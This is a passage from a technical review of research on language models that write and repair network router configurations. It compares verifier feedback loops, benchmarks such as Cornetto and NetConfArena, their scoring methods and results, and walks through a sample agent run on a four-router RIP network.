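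These results are odd because both systems should return invalid drafts for correction. Either the comparison scored drafts that had not been through the loop, or the loop failed on about half of them. The first seems likelier, because the paper does not identify the tool behind SLM_netconfig's verifier and lists self-verification and closed-loop feedback as future work. SLM_netconfig also fully met the request in 74% of cases, although only 57% of its configurations were valid. Some configurations therefore got full marks for their goal despite containing lines that a router might reject, so this score can hardly come from running or simulating the files.

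*Multi-Agent LLM System for Cisco Router Configuration* (Rozsíval, Matoušek and Kotala, 2025), a conference poster, describes a system in which the language model chooses the checks. The model (ChatGPT 5.0 or Llama) splits a request into subtasks and writes the commands for each. For validation, the system has Batfish and a catalogue of hand-written functions. The model selects the functions that seem relevant, writes the calls to them, and looks for parts of the change that none of them covers. The user receives a list of those parts, marked as unverified, with a suggested way to check each one.

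The checks are ordinary programs, but passing them means little if the model has chosen the wrong ones. The poster gives no success rate, iteration limit or cost. Rozsíval and colleagues also describe a translation system by Wei and others that relies more heavily on a language model. A parser checks the syntax, and a language model judges whether the original and the translation differ in meaning.

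*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (Qi, Yu and Huang, 2025), by contrast, describes a system that runs the configuration. The system starts the network in containers, loads the draft, and tests whether neighbouring routers connect and selected endpoints can reach each other. Agents in the benchmark *NetConfArena* (2026) also work with feedback from running networks. These checks run real software but cover only the connections and conditions that someone chose to test.

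A pure syntax check is at the other extreme. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), a model writes device settings in YANG, a language for structured network data, and the clearest result on feedback is about whether the YANG is valid. The test network has a three-stage Clos layout, a common arrangement of switches in data centres.

| System | Test | Checker | Limit | Main result |
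|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-NetCFG | 90 requests, 4 Cisco routers | Batfish | Value not given | 92.2% of requests correctly classified |
| SLM_netconfig | 99 Cisco requests | Verifier not named | Value not given | 57% fully valid syntax |
| Multi-agent Cisco system | Tasks on several devices | Batfish and hand-written functions, which a language model selects | Not given | No success rate |
| GraphCue | 628 cases for FRRouting, an open-source router program | Emulation in containers | 20 attempts | 88.2% passed |
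| Accessible Network Control | Three-stage Clos network | YANG syntax check | 5 iterations | 87.5% of invalid drafts corrected |
| Asadli and colleagues | 231 faulty networks, up to 754 routers | Batfish simulation | 30 steps | 40.8% average fix score with feedback (GPT-5 mini) |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they cannot rank the systems.

### One loop, from fault to submitted repair

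Asadli and colleagues took their tasks from Cornetto, the benchmark in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026). Each task starts with a working network into which the benchmark's software has introduced up to eight faults. The request is to restore the original behaviour. An example in the prompt concerns a wrong subnet mask, the setting that determines which addresses a router treats as belonging to a link. If the two ends of a link have different masks, the routers may fail to connect across it. A repair of that fault proceeds as follows:

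1. Software sends the model a description of eight tools and a budget of, say, 30 calls. The prompt contains no details of the network. At each step, the model writes down its reasoning and names one tool, and the software runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation.
2. The model requests the violated specifications. Each entry gives a type of requirement, a source, a destination and a status, for instance that a certain router should reach a certain prefix and currently does not.
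3. Using the topology and the list of routers, the model chooses a configuration file and requests its full text.
4. It finds the mask 255.255.255.0 where the other end of the link has 255.255.255.252, and submits a patch consisting of the old line and its replacement. The software applies the patch to a working copy, provided the old text occurs exactly once in the file.
5. The model calls the verifier. Batfish simulates the network's forwarding again, and the report lists which specifications the patch has fixed, which remain violated, and which held before but now fail.
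6. If the patch has broken something, the model can call a rollback tool that removes every patch since the last successful verification. Otherwise it goes on to the next fault.
7. The model submits the configuration. If it runs out of steps first, the software submits the working copy as it stands.

The prompt tells the model to verify its draft with Batfish before submitting, but nothing enforces this, and the model can submit even if verification fails. In Mondal and colleagues' loop, by contrast, a draft had to pass every check before it counted as finished.

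### Results with and without the verifier

Two scores measure the outcome. Let F be the number of violated specifications that the repair restores, U the number that remain violated, and R the number of regressions, which are specifications that held before the repair and fail after it. Then

fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

Suppose a fault violates ten specifications, and an agent restores six of them but breaks two others. The fix score is 6/12, or 50%, and the regression rate is 2/12, or about 17%. A complete repair needs a fix score of 100%, so an average of 40% does not mean that 40% of the networks worked again.

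| GPT-5 mini | Steps | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent without verifier calls | 30 | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with verifier calls | 10 | 28.5% | 2.0% | $0.023 |
| Agent with verifier calls | 20 | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent with verifier calls | 30 | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

Most of the agent's improvement over a single prompt came without verifier feedback. Reading files selectively and editing in several steps raised the fix score by 11 points and cut regressions by two thirds. The same change helped weaker open models more, with fix scores up to seven times as high. In their abstract, Asadli and colleagues report average gains of 12% in repair and 17% in safety, which they attribute partly to repeated validation. But those figures appear to come from the main comparison, in which they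 had disabled verifier calls until submission.

Verifier calls reduced GPT-5 mini's regression rate from 4.4% to 1.3%, but its fix score also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model, regressions fell from 5.6% to 2.9% and the fix score rose from 18.6% to 20.0%. The changes in fix score are hard to interpret because GPT-5 mini scored about two points lower with 30 steps than with 20, which Asadli and colleagues attribute partly to randomness. Qwen's gain of 1.4 points could therefore easily be chance. The drop in regressions is more convincing because it was about three points for both models.

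Surprisingly, feedback did not help GPT-5 mini repair more. The verifier's report used the same specifications as the final grading, so the agent could in effect see its score before submitting. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the reports made the model more cautious about editing. Verifier calls also use up steps, but raising the limit from 20 steps to 30 did not improve results, so a shortage of steps is probably not the whole explanation.

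Feedback from the verifier nearly halved the cost of a task at 30 steps. Without the verifier, the agent used its steps on tools that return long configuration files, which the model had to process.

Even the agent without verifier calls started with Batfish's list of violated specifications, so the experiment measures the value of checking again after an edit. A model that had to find the fault without any verifier output would probably do much worse, but the experiment doesn't measure how much worse.

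Feedback made a far bigger difference in a related task. In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, Hè and Apostolaki (2026) had a language model write logical rules describing how a network behaves, which a solver could use to answer questions about it. A second component, the Detractor, searched the network's recorded behaviour for counterexamples and returned them for repair. On an emulated network of 515 devices, the finished rules matched behaviour held back for testing 97.4% of the time, compared with 41% without the Detractor.

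Building the rules took three hours and cost $18.60. The Detractor also discarded bad rules, so some of the difference comes from filtering rather than the model's corrections. Still, the test used behaviour held out from the loop, so it is stronger evidence than a score on the checks that supplied the feedback. The result concerns models of networks, though, and may not carry over to writing configurations.

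### Retrieval, fine-tuning and extra attempts

GraphCue uses retrieval and a structured prompt, as well as feedback, to improve its results. Before drafting, it searches 3,500 solved cases for the network most similar to the new one and adds parts of that network's configuration to the prompt. A small neural network makes the comparison by turning each topology into a list of 32 numbers. Qi and colleagues tested three versions of the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all with the same checker and a limit of 20 attempts. The full version passed 88.2% of the 628 cases, the version without retrieval passed 71.8%, and the version with neither retrieval nor the structured prompt passed 53.8%.

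Since all three versions received feedback, the differences between them measure retrieval and prompting. Nobody ran GraphCue without its checker. The pass rates at earlier stages might have shown roughly how much the loop contributed, but the published numbers conflict. One figure is that 54% of all cases (about 339) had passed by the fifth attempt, while another is that 36% of the 554 eventual successes (about 199) had passed by then. Half of the attempts took under 6.5 seconds, including the check, so speed is less of a concern.

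*CEGS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also depends on finding a good example in vendors' manuals, which already contain worked configurations, usually for small networks. One neural network finds the relevant example, and another matches its parts to the devices in the target network. A language model then writes the configurations based on those matches. CEGS produced correct configurations for a network of 1,094 devices without human involvement, whereas the 2023 experiment used six routers. Liu and colleagues found that the best earlier synthesiser based on a language model was more than 30 times slower on average, even with experts helping it. The two systems differ in several ways, so this comparison can't show that feedback made CEGS faster.

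In *Accessible Network Control*, the model invented details on every input when it had no retrieved information about the network. Describing the retrieved information in ordinary language instead of configuration syntax raised accuracy to 76.92%.

The two systems by Lira and colleagues give a fairly direct estimate of the effect of fine-tuning because both use Zephyr. Training on about 5,100 question-and-answer pairs from Cisco's manuals raised fully valid syntax by 15 points and full success at the requested goal by 10. The training data had flaws. One pair gives a command that covers only addresses in 192.168.1.0/24 as the way to enable OSPF on all interfaces, so a model could learn a semantic error from it along with valid syntax. SLM_netconfig, the fine-tuned system, was also faster than the original LLM-NetCFG prototype, usually taking one to three minutes. Fine-tuning may not explain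 the whole difference, because SLM_netconfig ran on a graphics processor and the prototype ran on an ordinary Intel computer.

Extra attempts are the hardest factor to separate from feedback, because a loop always supplies both. In *Accessible Network Control*, only a third of the drafts were valid YANG at first, and the loop corrected 87.5% of the others within five iterations. That looks like strong evidence for feedback. But suppose the software had thrown away each invalid draft and requested a new one with no explanation, and that every new draft had the same one-in-three chance of being valid. The probability of at least one valid draft in five would be

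1 − (2/3)^5 ≈ 87%

which is almost exactly the reported rate. Real requests vary in difficulty, and one that fails once is more likely to fail again, so blind retries would probably do worse than this. Only an experiment with blind retries could establish how much worse.

Researchers in other fields have compared feedback with fresh attempts. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a model wrote lists of rules for problems such as random grids. Feedback from a verifier gave about 14 percentage points more verified coverage than independent restarts under the same limits. The paper also cites two studies of deterministic tasks in which fresh attempts did as well as feedback for the same budget. Router configuration may be closer to those tasks, because a configuration checker such as Batfish normally returns the same result for the same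 file. No published study of router configurations appears to include this comparison.

### Why loops converge or stall

A report helps more when it shows where the problem is. *SpecLoop* (2026), a system in which a model writes specifications for hardware designs, tested this by varying the feedback while keeping the number of retries the same. One version returned only "pass" or "fail", and another returned compiler errors and counterexamples. The detailed reports gave the best results overall, but repeated attempts with only a pass or fail verdict still beat a single draft.

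The Batfish reports in the repair experiment describe symptoms in detail. The benchmark's faults change less than 1% of the configuration lines on average, but a single task can disrupt up to half of the specifications, so a report may list hundreds of failed paths without naming the faulty line. This probably explains why the agents spent most of their steps reading files and called the verifier only two or three times per task. In contrast, each counterexample from Hè and Apostolaki identifies the incorrect rule, and a rule needed 2.8 rounds on average.

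GraphCue's software goes further by turning failures into instructions. If an interface is missing, the next prompt includes an instruction to attach it. If two routers fail to connect, the prompt specifies the neighbour and the parameters it needs. This resembles the human help that GPT-4 needed in 2023, when describing the symptom was often not enough. It works only for failures whose fix someone has anticipated, and Qi and colleagues did not test it separately.

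Loops also stall when a repair undoes earlier progress. The rollback tool limits this, but it discards every patch made since the last successful verification, including good ones. More attempts can also leave a network in worse condition. Qwen's regression rate rose when it had more steps, and Asadli and colleagues suspect that the model lost track of the growing history. To save space, their software removes tool outputs more than five steps old, leaving only the model's own notes on them.

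Most of the agents tended to use their whole budget. GPT-5 mini had a lower fix score with a limit of 10 steps than with a single prompt, and steps after 20 added nothing. The best limit may differ for other models and tasks.

The systems also differ in what they return when they reach the limit. GraphCue returns its best attempt with the final report, so an engineer can see which tests failed. The repair agent's software submits the current files whether or not they pass. LLM-NetCFG has a threshold to prevent endless loops, but Lira and colleagues do not specify what happens to a configuration that reaches it.

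## Benchmarks of configurations written without verifier feedback

How much a correction loop can contribute depends on how often the model errs without one. Benchmarks measure that error rate by giving a model a task and running a checker only to score its answer. In one test, a recent chatbot wrote configuration files for a six-router network that gave every router all the routes it needed. In another, the best model was given 231 faulty networks to repair and left three out of four at least partly broken. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and the benchmarks also differ in what they accept as a correct configuration.

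### NetConfEval and NETLLMBENCH

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the early baseline. Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues (2024) extended their work on NETBUDDY into four tasks in *NetConfEval*: translating English requirements into a formal specification, translating those requirements into calls to a network controller's functions, writing Python code that computes paths, and writing router configurations.

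The first task repeated NETBUDDY's translation test on a larger scale, with 3,200 requirements for a network of 33 routers. GPT-4-Turbo translated batches of 20 without error, at about a tenth of the cost of translating them one at a time. When batches approached 100 requirements, the models' answers ended before they were complete. GPT-4-Turbo also chose the right controller function almost every time, although it occasionally merged two requirements into one call.

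In the third task, Wang and colleagues ran test cases on GPT-4-Turbo's path-finding code. When a test failed, they compared returning the error to the model with asking for new code without showing it the error. Returning the error reduced the number of attempts for the two harder kinds of path requirement. For the two easier kinds, the model often succeeded on its first attempt, and asking for new code could be enough.

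For the fourth task, the most relevant here, Wang and colleagues took four small networks from the Kathará emulator's examples. Two used OSPF, one used the older protocol RIP, and one had two routers exchanging routes over BGP. Each router's configuration had about ten lines, and the prompts described the steps needed. They tested four ways of supplying the manual, and with each one GPT-4-Turbo wrote the FRRouting files for each network five times.

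Even for these small networks, many files failed to load. For the simpler OSPF network, no file loaded when the model had no manual, and only one in five loaded with the entire manual in the prompt. For the other OSPF network, which had several areas (groups of routers that share detailed link information), three out of five files loaded with the entire manual. In the most reliable method, the model first chose a section from the table of contents and then received only that section. This produced correct configurations for all the networks. Automatic retrieval of passages worked almost as well but failed on the simpler OSPF network, because the retrieved passages were not relevant to configuring OSPF.

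Each file that loaded then received a similarity score between 0 and 1. FRRouting printed the configuration in a standard order, and a Python library compared the output with the reference file. The score did not depend on whether the routers exchanged the right routes.

Aykurt, Blenk and Kellerer (2024) tested configurations in *NETLLMBENCH* by emulating the network with a tool that *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) identifies as Kathará. They describe prompting and emulation as a closed loop, so their benchmark may measure the effect of some feedback as well as the quality of first drafts. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* criticises both 2024 benchmarks for relying on substitutes for correctness, such as text similarity and ping tests.

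### What text similarity and ping tests miss

Two files can look different and have the same effect. Politis (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, gives the example of a Cisco router with four ports on which an engineer wants to enable OSPF. One line is enough:

```
network 195.251.0.0 0.0.255.255 area 0
```

The second number marks which bits of the address may vary, so the line covers every port whose address begins with 195.251. The engineer could instead write four lines, one for each port, each with the port's full address and a second number of 0.0.0.0, which allows no bit to vary.

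Both versions enable OSPF on the same four ports, but a common measure of text similarity scores them at about 0.55 out of 1. Printing the lines in a standard order, as Wang and colleagues did, would not help, because the lines themselves differ. However, the versions are equivalent only for the router as it stands. If someone later adds a port with the address 195.251.48.1, only the first version will enable OSPF on it.

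Configuration files can also look almost identical and behave very differently. In Cornetto, the benchmark of faulty networks, the faults change an average of 0.44% of the configuration lines, so the average broken network would score above 99% on matching lines before any repair.

A ping test examines the running network, but it checks only whether one address gets a reply from another. GPT-4's faulty no-transit filter from 2023 would have passed any ping test between the customer and an internet provider, because it permitted too much. Only a ping from one provider to another, which should get no reply, would have revealed the error. A successful ping also doesn't show which path the packets took, whether an access list blocks other kinds of traffic, or whether the connection would survive a link failure.

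More recent work puts greater weight on how the configured network behaves. *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document circulated for comment), proposes a separate layer of metrics for whether the network functions correctly. Cornetto checks thousands of properties for each network rather than running a handful of tests.

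### How Cornetto builds its problems

A group at ETH Zürich published Cornetto in April 2026. Operators rarely release their configurations or records of past faults, so the group generated both. The layouts come from a public collection of real networks, and the configurations are in a Cisco-style language.

The software first plans a working network by dividing the routers into autonomous systems, assigning addresses, and deciding which routers communicate over which protocols. It then writes configurations that implement the plan, ensuring that every feature has what it depends on. For instance, two linked routers need addresses in the same block, and any route map applied to a neighbour must exist.

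Next, the software introduces faults from a library of 27 types. These examples show their range:

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| A BGP neighbour has the wrong AS number | The session cannot form |
| The outbound route map for a neighbour is missing | Internal routes leak to the neighbour |
| A route map clause says "deny" where it said "permit" | The router stops announcing some routes |
| An OSPF link has an extreme cost | Traffic moves to other paths |
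| A border router no longer passes BGP routes into OSPF | Routers inside lose outside destinations |
| An access list begins with a rule that denies everything | The port drops all traffic the list applies to |

Testing every combination of faults would take far too many problems, so the group covered every feasible pair of faults instead, which took 50 sets of two to eight faults. They added 27 sets with one fault each and applied all 77 sets to three networks, one with fewer than 50 routers, one with 50 to 100, and one with more than 100. This gives 231 problems, 81 with a single fault and 150 with several. The networks range from 20 to 754 routers and have 16,100 lines of configuration on average.

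The specification comes from the correct network. Batfish simulates its forwarding, and the software extracts every property of four types that holds there:

- **Reachability:** traffic from router r can reach prefix p.
- **Isolation:** traffic from r cannot reach p.
- **Waypointing:** traffic from r to p always passes through router w.
- **Load balancing:** traffic from r to p uses n paths.

An average network has about 12,700 such properties, and the faults violate about 1,500 of them. The model receives the topology, the faulty files and the list of violated properties. It returns a diagnosis, a list of suspected faulty routers, and edits that each give the old text and its replacement. Batfish then simulates the edited network, and the software checks all the properties again.

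An automatically extracted specification is thorough, but it also includes things the correct network merely happened to do. If a repair restores a connection over a different path, reachability holds again but a waypointing property may not, even if the operator would have accepted either path. Some repairs that Cornetto marks as incomplete might therefore be good enough in practice.

The test is lenient in that its specification covers only one environment, so a repair can get full marks even if the network would lose connections when a link fails. The group chose this limit, reasoning that models already struggle with one environment and would do no better across many.

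### Scoring a repair

The fix score and regression rate introduced earlier come from Cornetto. If the faults violate ten properties and a model restores eight of them but breaks two others, the fix score is 8/12, or 67%, and the regression rate is 2/12, or 17%.

Without the two regressions, the fix score would have been 8/10. A regression therefore both raises the regression rate and lowers the fix score. Cornetto counts a problem as fully solved only if the fix score is 100%, which means no violation remains and the repair has caused no new ones.

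The regression rate compares new violations with the original violations, not with the properties that held before the repair. In a network with 12,700 properties and 1,500 violations, a repair that broke 150 healthy properties would have a regression rate of 150/(1,500 + 150), or 9%, even though it broke only 1.3% of the healthy properties. A model can also achieve a low rate by changing little, and one that changes nothing scores zero on both measures.

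Every property has equal weight, so the scores measure how widespread the damage is, which does not always match how serious it is. If 80 routers lose their route to one prefix, that counts as 80 violations, whether the prefix belongs to a hospital or a test machine.

### Results for nine models

The ETH group gave each model the configuration of the whole network, or as much of it as would fit. "Routers found" combines the share of faulty routers that the model identified with the share of routers it flagged that were faulty.

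| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully solved | Routers found | Diagnosis | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% | 76.5% | 76.8% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% | 73.7% | 70.2% | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% | 70.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 60.7% | 65.6% | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% | 59.8% | 64.1% | $0.42 |
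| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% | 58.1% | 60.6% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 57.5% | 58.3% | $0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.5% | 4.9% | about 3% | 17.1% | 45.2% | $0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 2.0% | about 1% | 15.2% | 12.5% | Not given |

The original table in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* lists the last two success rates as 0.03 and 0.01 in a column of percentages. These must be fractions, because solving just one of the 231 problems would give a rate of 0.43%. They correspond to about seven problems for Grok and two or three for GPT-OSS-20B.

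GPT-5.2 solved the most problems, but its 25.5% is only about three problems ahead of Claude Opus 4.5's 24.3%. For a success rate near 25% on 231 problems, chance alone gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank the four models that solved more than 20%.

These four models differ much more in how they fail. A solved problem has a fix score of 100%, so their results on unsolved problems can be calculated from the averages. On those problems, GPT-5.2 had an average fix score of about 43% and a regression rate of about 12%, compared with about 26% and 5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude solved nearly as many networks as GPT-5.2 but was more cautious on the rest, repairing and breaking less.

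An engineer who will finish the job by hand might prefer GPT-5.2's larger partial repairs. If software loaded the edits straight onto routers, Claude's lower regression rate of 5% would matter more, though it would still be far too high for most networks.

The diagnosis column is weaker evidence than the other columns. Batfish cannot grade written explanations, so three language models compared each one with the true list of faults. Two of these judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, were also among the nine models tested. The group averaged the judges' scores to reduce bias.

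Better diagnoses were only moderately associated with better repairs, and some models identified a fault correctly but failed to repair it. This is plausible for many of the faults, since a model could, for example, recognise that a neighbour has the wrong AS number but put the right one in the wrong place.

### Network size, number of faults and context

Fix scores fell steadily as prompts got longer. Prompts for larger networks contain more configuration lines, more violated properties and larger topologies. The experiment doesn't separate these factors, so it can't show whether models have trouble with the network itself or with finding a few relevant lines in a long prompt.

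In a second test, the group gave the models only the files that contained faults, though an engineer would not know in advance which files those were. Most models did worse than when they were given the whole network, probably because many faults show up only when one compares files. For example, if the two ends of a link have different subnet masks, the correct mask is in the neighbour's file, not the faulty one.

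A third test let the model choose which files to read before attempting a repair. GPT-5 mini selected 82.6% of the faulty files, and its fix score rose by 5.7 points while its regression rate fell by 2 points. Gemini 3 Flash selected 68.1%, and its fix score fell by 4.7 points. Choosing files thus helps only if the model finds most of the faulty ones. It may also help weaker models more, since Gemini 3 Flash already did well when given the entire network, but two models are too few to tell.

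Configurations with several faults were harder to repair completely. As the number of faults rose, the models found a much smaller share of them, although the faults they reported were slightly more likely to be real. The ETH group suggests that the models tend to stop looking once they have found at least one fault, which is easy when there are many. Even if a model never stopped early and had an independent 80% chance of repairing each of eight faults, it would repair all eight only 17% of the time.

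Most models also had lower fix scores when the faults violated a larger share of the properties. The decline was steepest for GPT-5.1 and fairly small for GPT-5.2.

### The argument for a verifier loop

The ETH group concluded from these results that reliable automation requires repeated repair guided by formal verification. Their experiment shows that a single answer is not reliable enough, but it does not test verifier-guided repair. The models got one retry, and only if the software could not apply their edits, for example because the text to replace was not in the file. No model received feedback on whether its repair had worked. The project's code repository, nsg-ethz's *Cornetto Benchmark*, lists retry-on-failure and agentic modes, but the published comparison of nine models used neither.

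A verifier could also prevent regressions without a feedback loop if software ran Batfish once on each proposed repair and discarded those that failed. With GPT-5.2, an operator would then accept about a quarter of the repairs and handle the rest by hand. Feedback is worthwhile only if it makes some of the rejected repairs acceptable. In the later experiment with agents on the same 231 problems, the benefit was clearer for safety than for repair.

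Both uses require the specification. Cornetto has one because it built the correct network before introducing faults. An operator could extract a similar list from a configuration saved before a fault appeared, but has no such configuration for a new design or a network that never worked properly.

### Results with newer models

There appear to be no published Cornetto results for the largest models released since GPT-5.2. Two other studies used newer models, but on different tasks.

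Politis tested the free versions of three chatbots on writing configurations from scratch. Each received the same short prompt and a diagram of two autonomous systems with three Cisco routers each. The routers were to use OSPF inside each system and BGP between the two systems. Politis pasted the first answers into emulated routers and compared the resulting routing tables with those from a configuration written by hand. Each router should have learned six prefixes, and its score is the share of those that appeared in its table.

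| Chatbot | Two border routers | Four inner routers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Le Chat (Mistral Medium 3) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

In Gemini's configurations, the border routers passed OSPF routes into BGP but not BGP routes into OSPF. As a result, the border routers had routes to every destination, but the routers behind them had routes only within their own autonomous system. This fault is one of the 27 in Cornetto's library. Le Chat's configurations passed no routes in either direction and ran OSPF on the link meant for BGP.

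ChatGPT's result was perfect, whereas GPT-4-Turbo failed to write a loadable OSPF file without a manual in 2024, though the router software and prompts were different. ChatGPT's result also comes from only one answer for one small network. Politis scored only missing routes, assuming that no table would contain extra ones. A configuration that leaked routes could therefore get full marks, and the task had no filtering policy that a leak would violate.

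*RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can cope with much larger networks. Its agents read configurations rather than writing them, and predicted which path traffic would take before and after a change. An answer counted as correct only if both paths matched exactly. GPT-5.4 reached 99.5% accuracy on a data centre network of 50,000 routers when it could use tools that extract specific pieces of configuration. When every configuration was included in full, the prompt exceeded the model's limit at 500 routers.

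GPT-5.4 could therefore still work with large networks, provided it could look up what it needed. But the data centre networks in the test are very regular, which makes it easier to know where to look. On connected data centres and combinations of changes, accuracy fell from over 90% with dozens of routers to just over 70% with thousands. Repairing a network is harder still, because the model has to find an edit that produces the right paths without changing any others.

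Ding and colleagues used Batfish to calculate the correct answers for networks of up to about 8,000 routers. On larger networks, Batfish ran out of memory on a server with one terabyte, so they built networks whose paths they could derive by hand. Batfish took more than an hour to analyse one traffic flow in a network of 3,000 routers. At that speed, a loop that called it after every edit would take most of a working day to make a handful of corrections.

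## Trials on emulated networks and reports from operators

An emulated network runs real router software instead of Batfish's model of it, so a language model can type commands, read the router's replies and correct its mistakes as an engineer would. In a trial from August 2026, the best agent configured 85% of small test networks correctly, but each configuration was tested only with the links and route announcements present in that run. Large operators have also published accounts of using language models on their networks. In the most detailed account, the model looks for faulty devices and engineers decide what to do about them.

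### The NetConfArena trial

A group at Tsinghua University built the tasks for the *NetConfArena* trial from vendor manuals, public tutorials and lab exercises. For each task, a language model extracted the topology, the goal and a worked solution, and broke the goal into testable parts. People reviewed the results, and software then loaded each worked solution into an emulator to confirm that it passed the task's tests.

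This produced 96 task templates, of which 41 concern BGP, 31 concern MPLS (which forwards packets by short labels instead of addresses), 13 concern OSPF, and 11 cover static routes, RIP and tunnels. Software filled in each template five times with different addresses, interfaces and protocol settings, which made 480 tasks and reduced the chance that memorised solutions would work.

The networks run in GNS3, an emulator that can load vendors' own router software, and the agents type commands in the vendor's language. At each turn, an agent chooses one of five actions:

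- read the configuration of one or more routers;
- apply configuration commands and see the router's reply to each;
- run a diagnostic command, such as a ping or a request for the routing table;
- wait for a set time;
- submit the network as finished.

A run ends when the agent submits or has used 20 turns. Hidden tests then run diagnostic commands on the routers and compare the output with fixed rules. One BGP test checks that a router's best routes to a neighbouring network use the preferred of two links. An agent completes the task only if the network passes every test.

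In NetConfArena, the agent never sees the hidden tests. It chooses its own checks and decides when to stop, whereas in the correction loop a verifier determines whether a draft is finished.

The group tested two Qwen3 models from Alibaba and two V4 models from DeepSeek, each with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out more reasoning before it acts. It recorded 3,840 runs across the eight resulting agents.

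| Model | Thinking | Tasks completed | Average share of tests passed | Submitted a faulty network | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 4.6% | 33.7% | 12.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 9.4% | 45.7% | 46.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 23.3% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 42.1% | 72.8% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 65.6% | 91.4% | 14.8% | 35.0% |
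| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 79.4% | 93.3% | 7.9% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 85.2% | 96.1% | 3.3% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 73.8% | 86.2% | 9.8% | 13.1% |

The share of tests passed overstates the agents' performance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking turned off passed 91.4% of the tests on average but left a third of the networks at least partly wrong.

The agents also could not reliably tell when they had finished. Slightly more than half of the networks that Qwen3-32B with thinking submitted were faulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking rarely submitted a faulty network, but it often failed to stop. Its network passed in 85.2% of runs, but it submitted a correct network in only 73.1%, so in about 12% of runs it was still working on a correct network when it ran out of turns. An independent verifier could help with both problems if it checked the right properties.

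Thinking helped the weaker models but hurt the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With thinking on, it sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, which the interface does not allow. After the error message, it submitted the untouched network instead of sending the actions one at a time. It submitted the network without configuring anything in 7.9% of runs, which could account for about two thirds of its drop in completed tasks. The problem is in how the model uses the interface rather than in its understanding of routing, and a small change to the software around the model might prevent it.

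The results also confirm that text similarity is a poor measure of whether a model completes its tasks. With thinking enabled, Qwen3-32B completed 42.1% of tasks, up from 23.3%, but the overlap between its changes and the worked solutions stayed at 0.68 out of 1.

An agent that solved a task once could fail the same task with different addresses. Differences between versions of the same template accounted for more than half of the variation in scores for a typical agent. The experiment can't separate the effect of the addresses from randomness in the models' output. It also included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best models available in August 2026 might have scored higher than 85%.

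### A run of 19 turns

One successful run shows what an agent can learn from a live router. Four routers form a ring:

```
       Core
      /    \
   Aria    Brick
      \    /
       Eason
```

The routers exchange routes with RIP, which prefers the path with the fewest hops and treats a distance of 16 as unreachable. Core has three prefixes, 1.1.1.0/24 (P1), 11.11.11.0/24 (P2) and 111.111.111.0/24 (P3). All traffic for P1 must enter Core over the link from Brick. Brick must avoid its direct link to Core when it sends traffic to P2. Eason must have no route to P3, although Aria and Brick need one. To meet these requirements, the agent uses the offset list, a command that adds a number to the distance of matching routes.

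1. In turns 1 and 2, the agent reads the four configurations, sees that Core does not announce the three prefixes, and adds them to RIP.
2. In turn 3, it tries to add 5 to P1's distance in Core's announcements to Aria. Core rejects the command as invalid, because the agent has entered it inside an access list instead of the "router rip" block.
3. In turn 4, it enters the command in the right block and sets a similar penalty for P2 on Brick.
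4. In turn 5, it tries to cut Eason off from P3 by adding 16 to P3's distance in Core's announcements to Aria.
5. In turns 6 to 8, it waits 30 seconds and asks for routing tables. Brick now avoids its direct link for P2. But Aria still sends P1 traffic straight to Core, and Aria has lost its route to P3, while Eason still reaches P3 through Brick.
6. In turn 9, it reads Core's configuration and finds that the P1 penalty has gone. The P3 command replaced it, because both applied to the same port in the same direction.
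7. In turns 10 and 11, it removes the P3 command, restores the P1 penalty, and confirms that P1 traffic from all three routers now arrives through Brick.
8. In turns 12 to 14, it moves the P3 rule to Eason. Eason rejects the first version of the command, and the agent corrects it and applies it to both of Eason's ports.
9. In turns 15 to 18, it waits again, rechecks every rule, and pings P3 from the other routers. Aria and Brick receive five replies out of five, and Eason receives none.
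10. In turn 19, it submits the network, which passes every hidden test.

In 2023, GPT-4 also put a command outside its proper block, and a person had to correct it. This agent corrected its mistake using only the router's error message. The lost P1 penalty was harder to notice because Core accepted the P3 command without a warning. The agent found it only because it checked the routes and then reread the configuration.

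### How the agents failed

The Tsinghua group read failed runs and described four patterns in them. It does not report how often each pattern occurred, so their relative frequency is unknown, but the recorded actions provide some indirect evidence.

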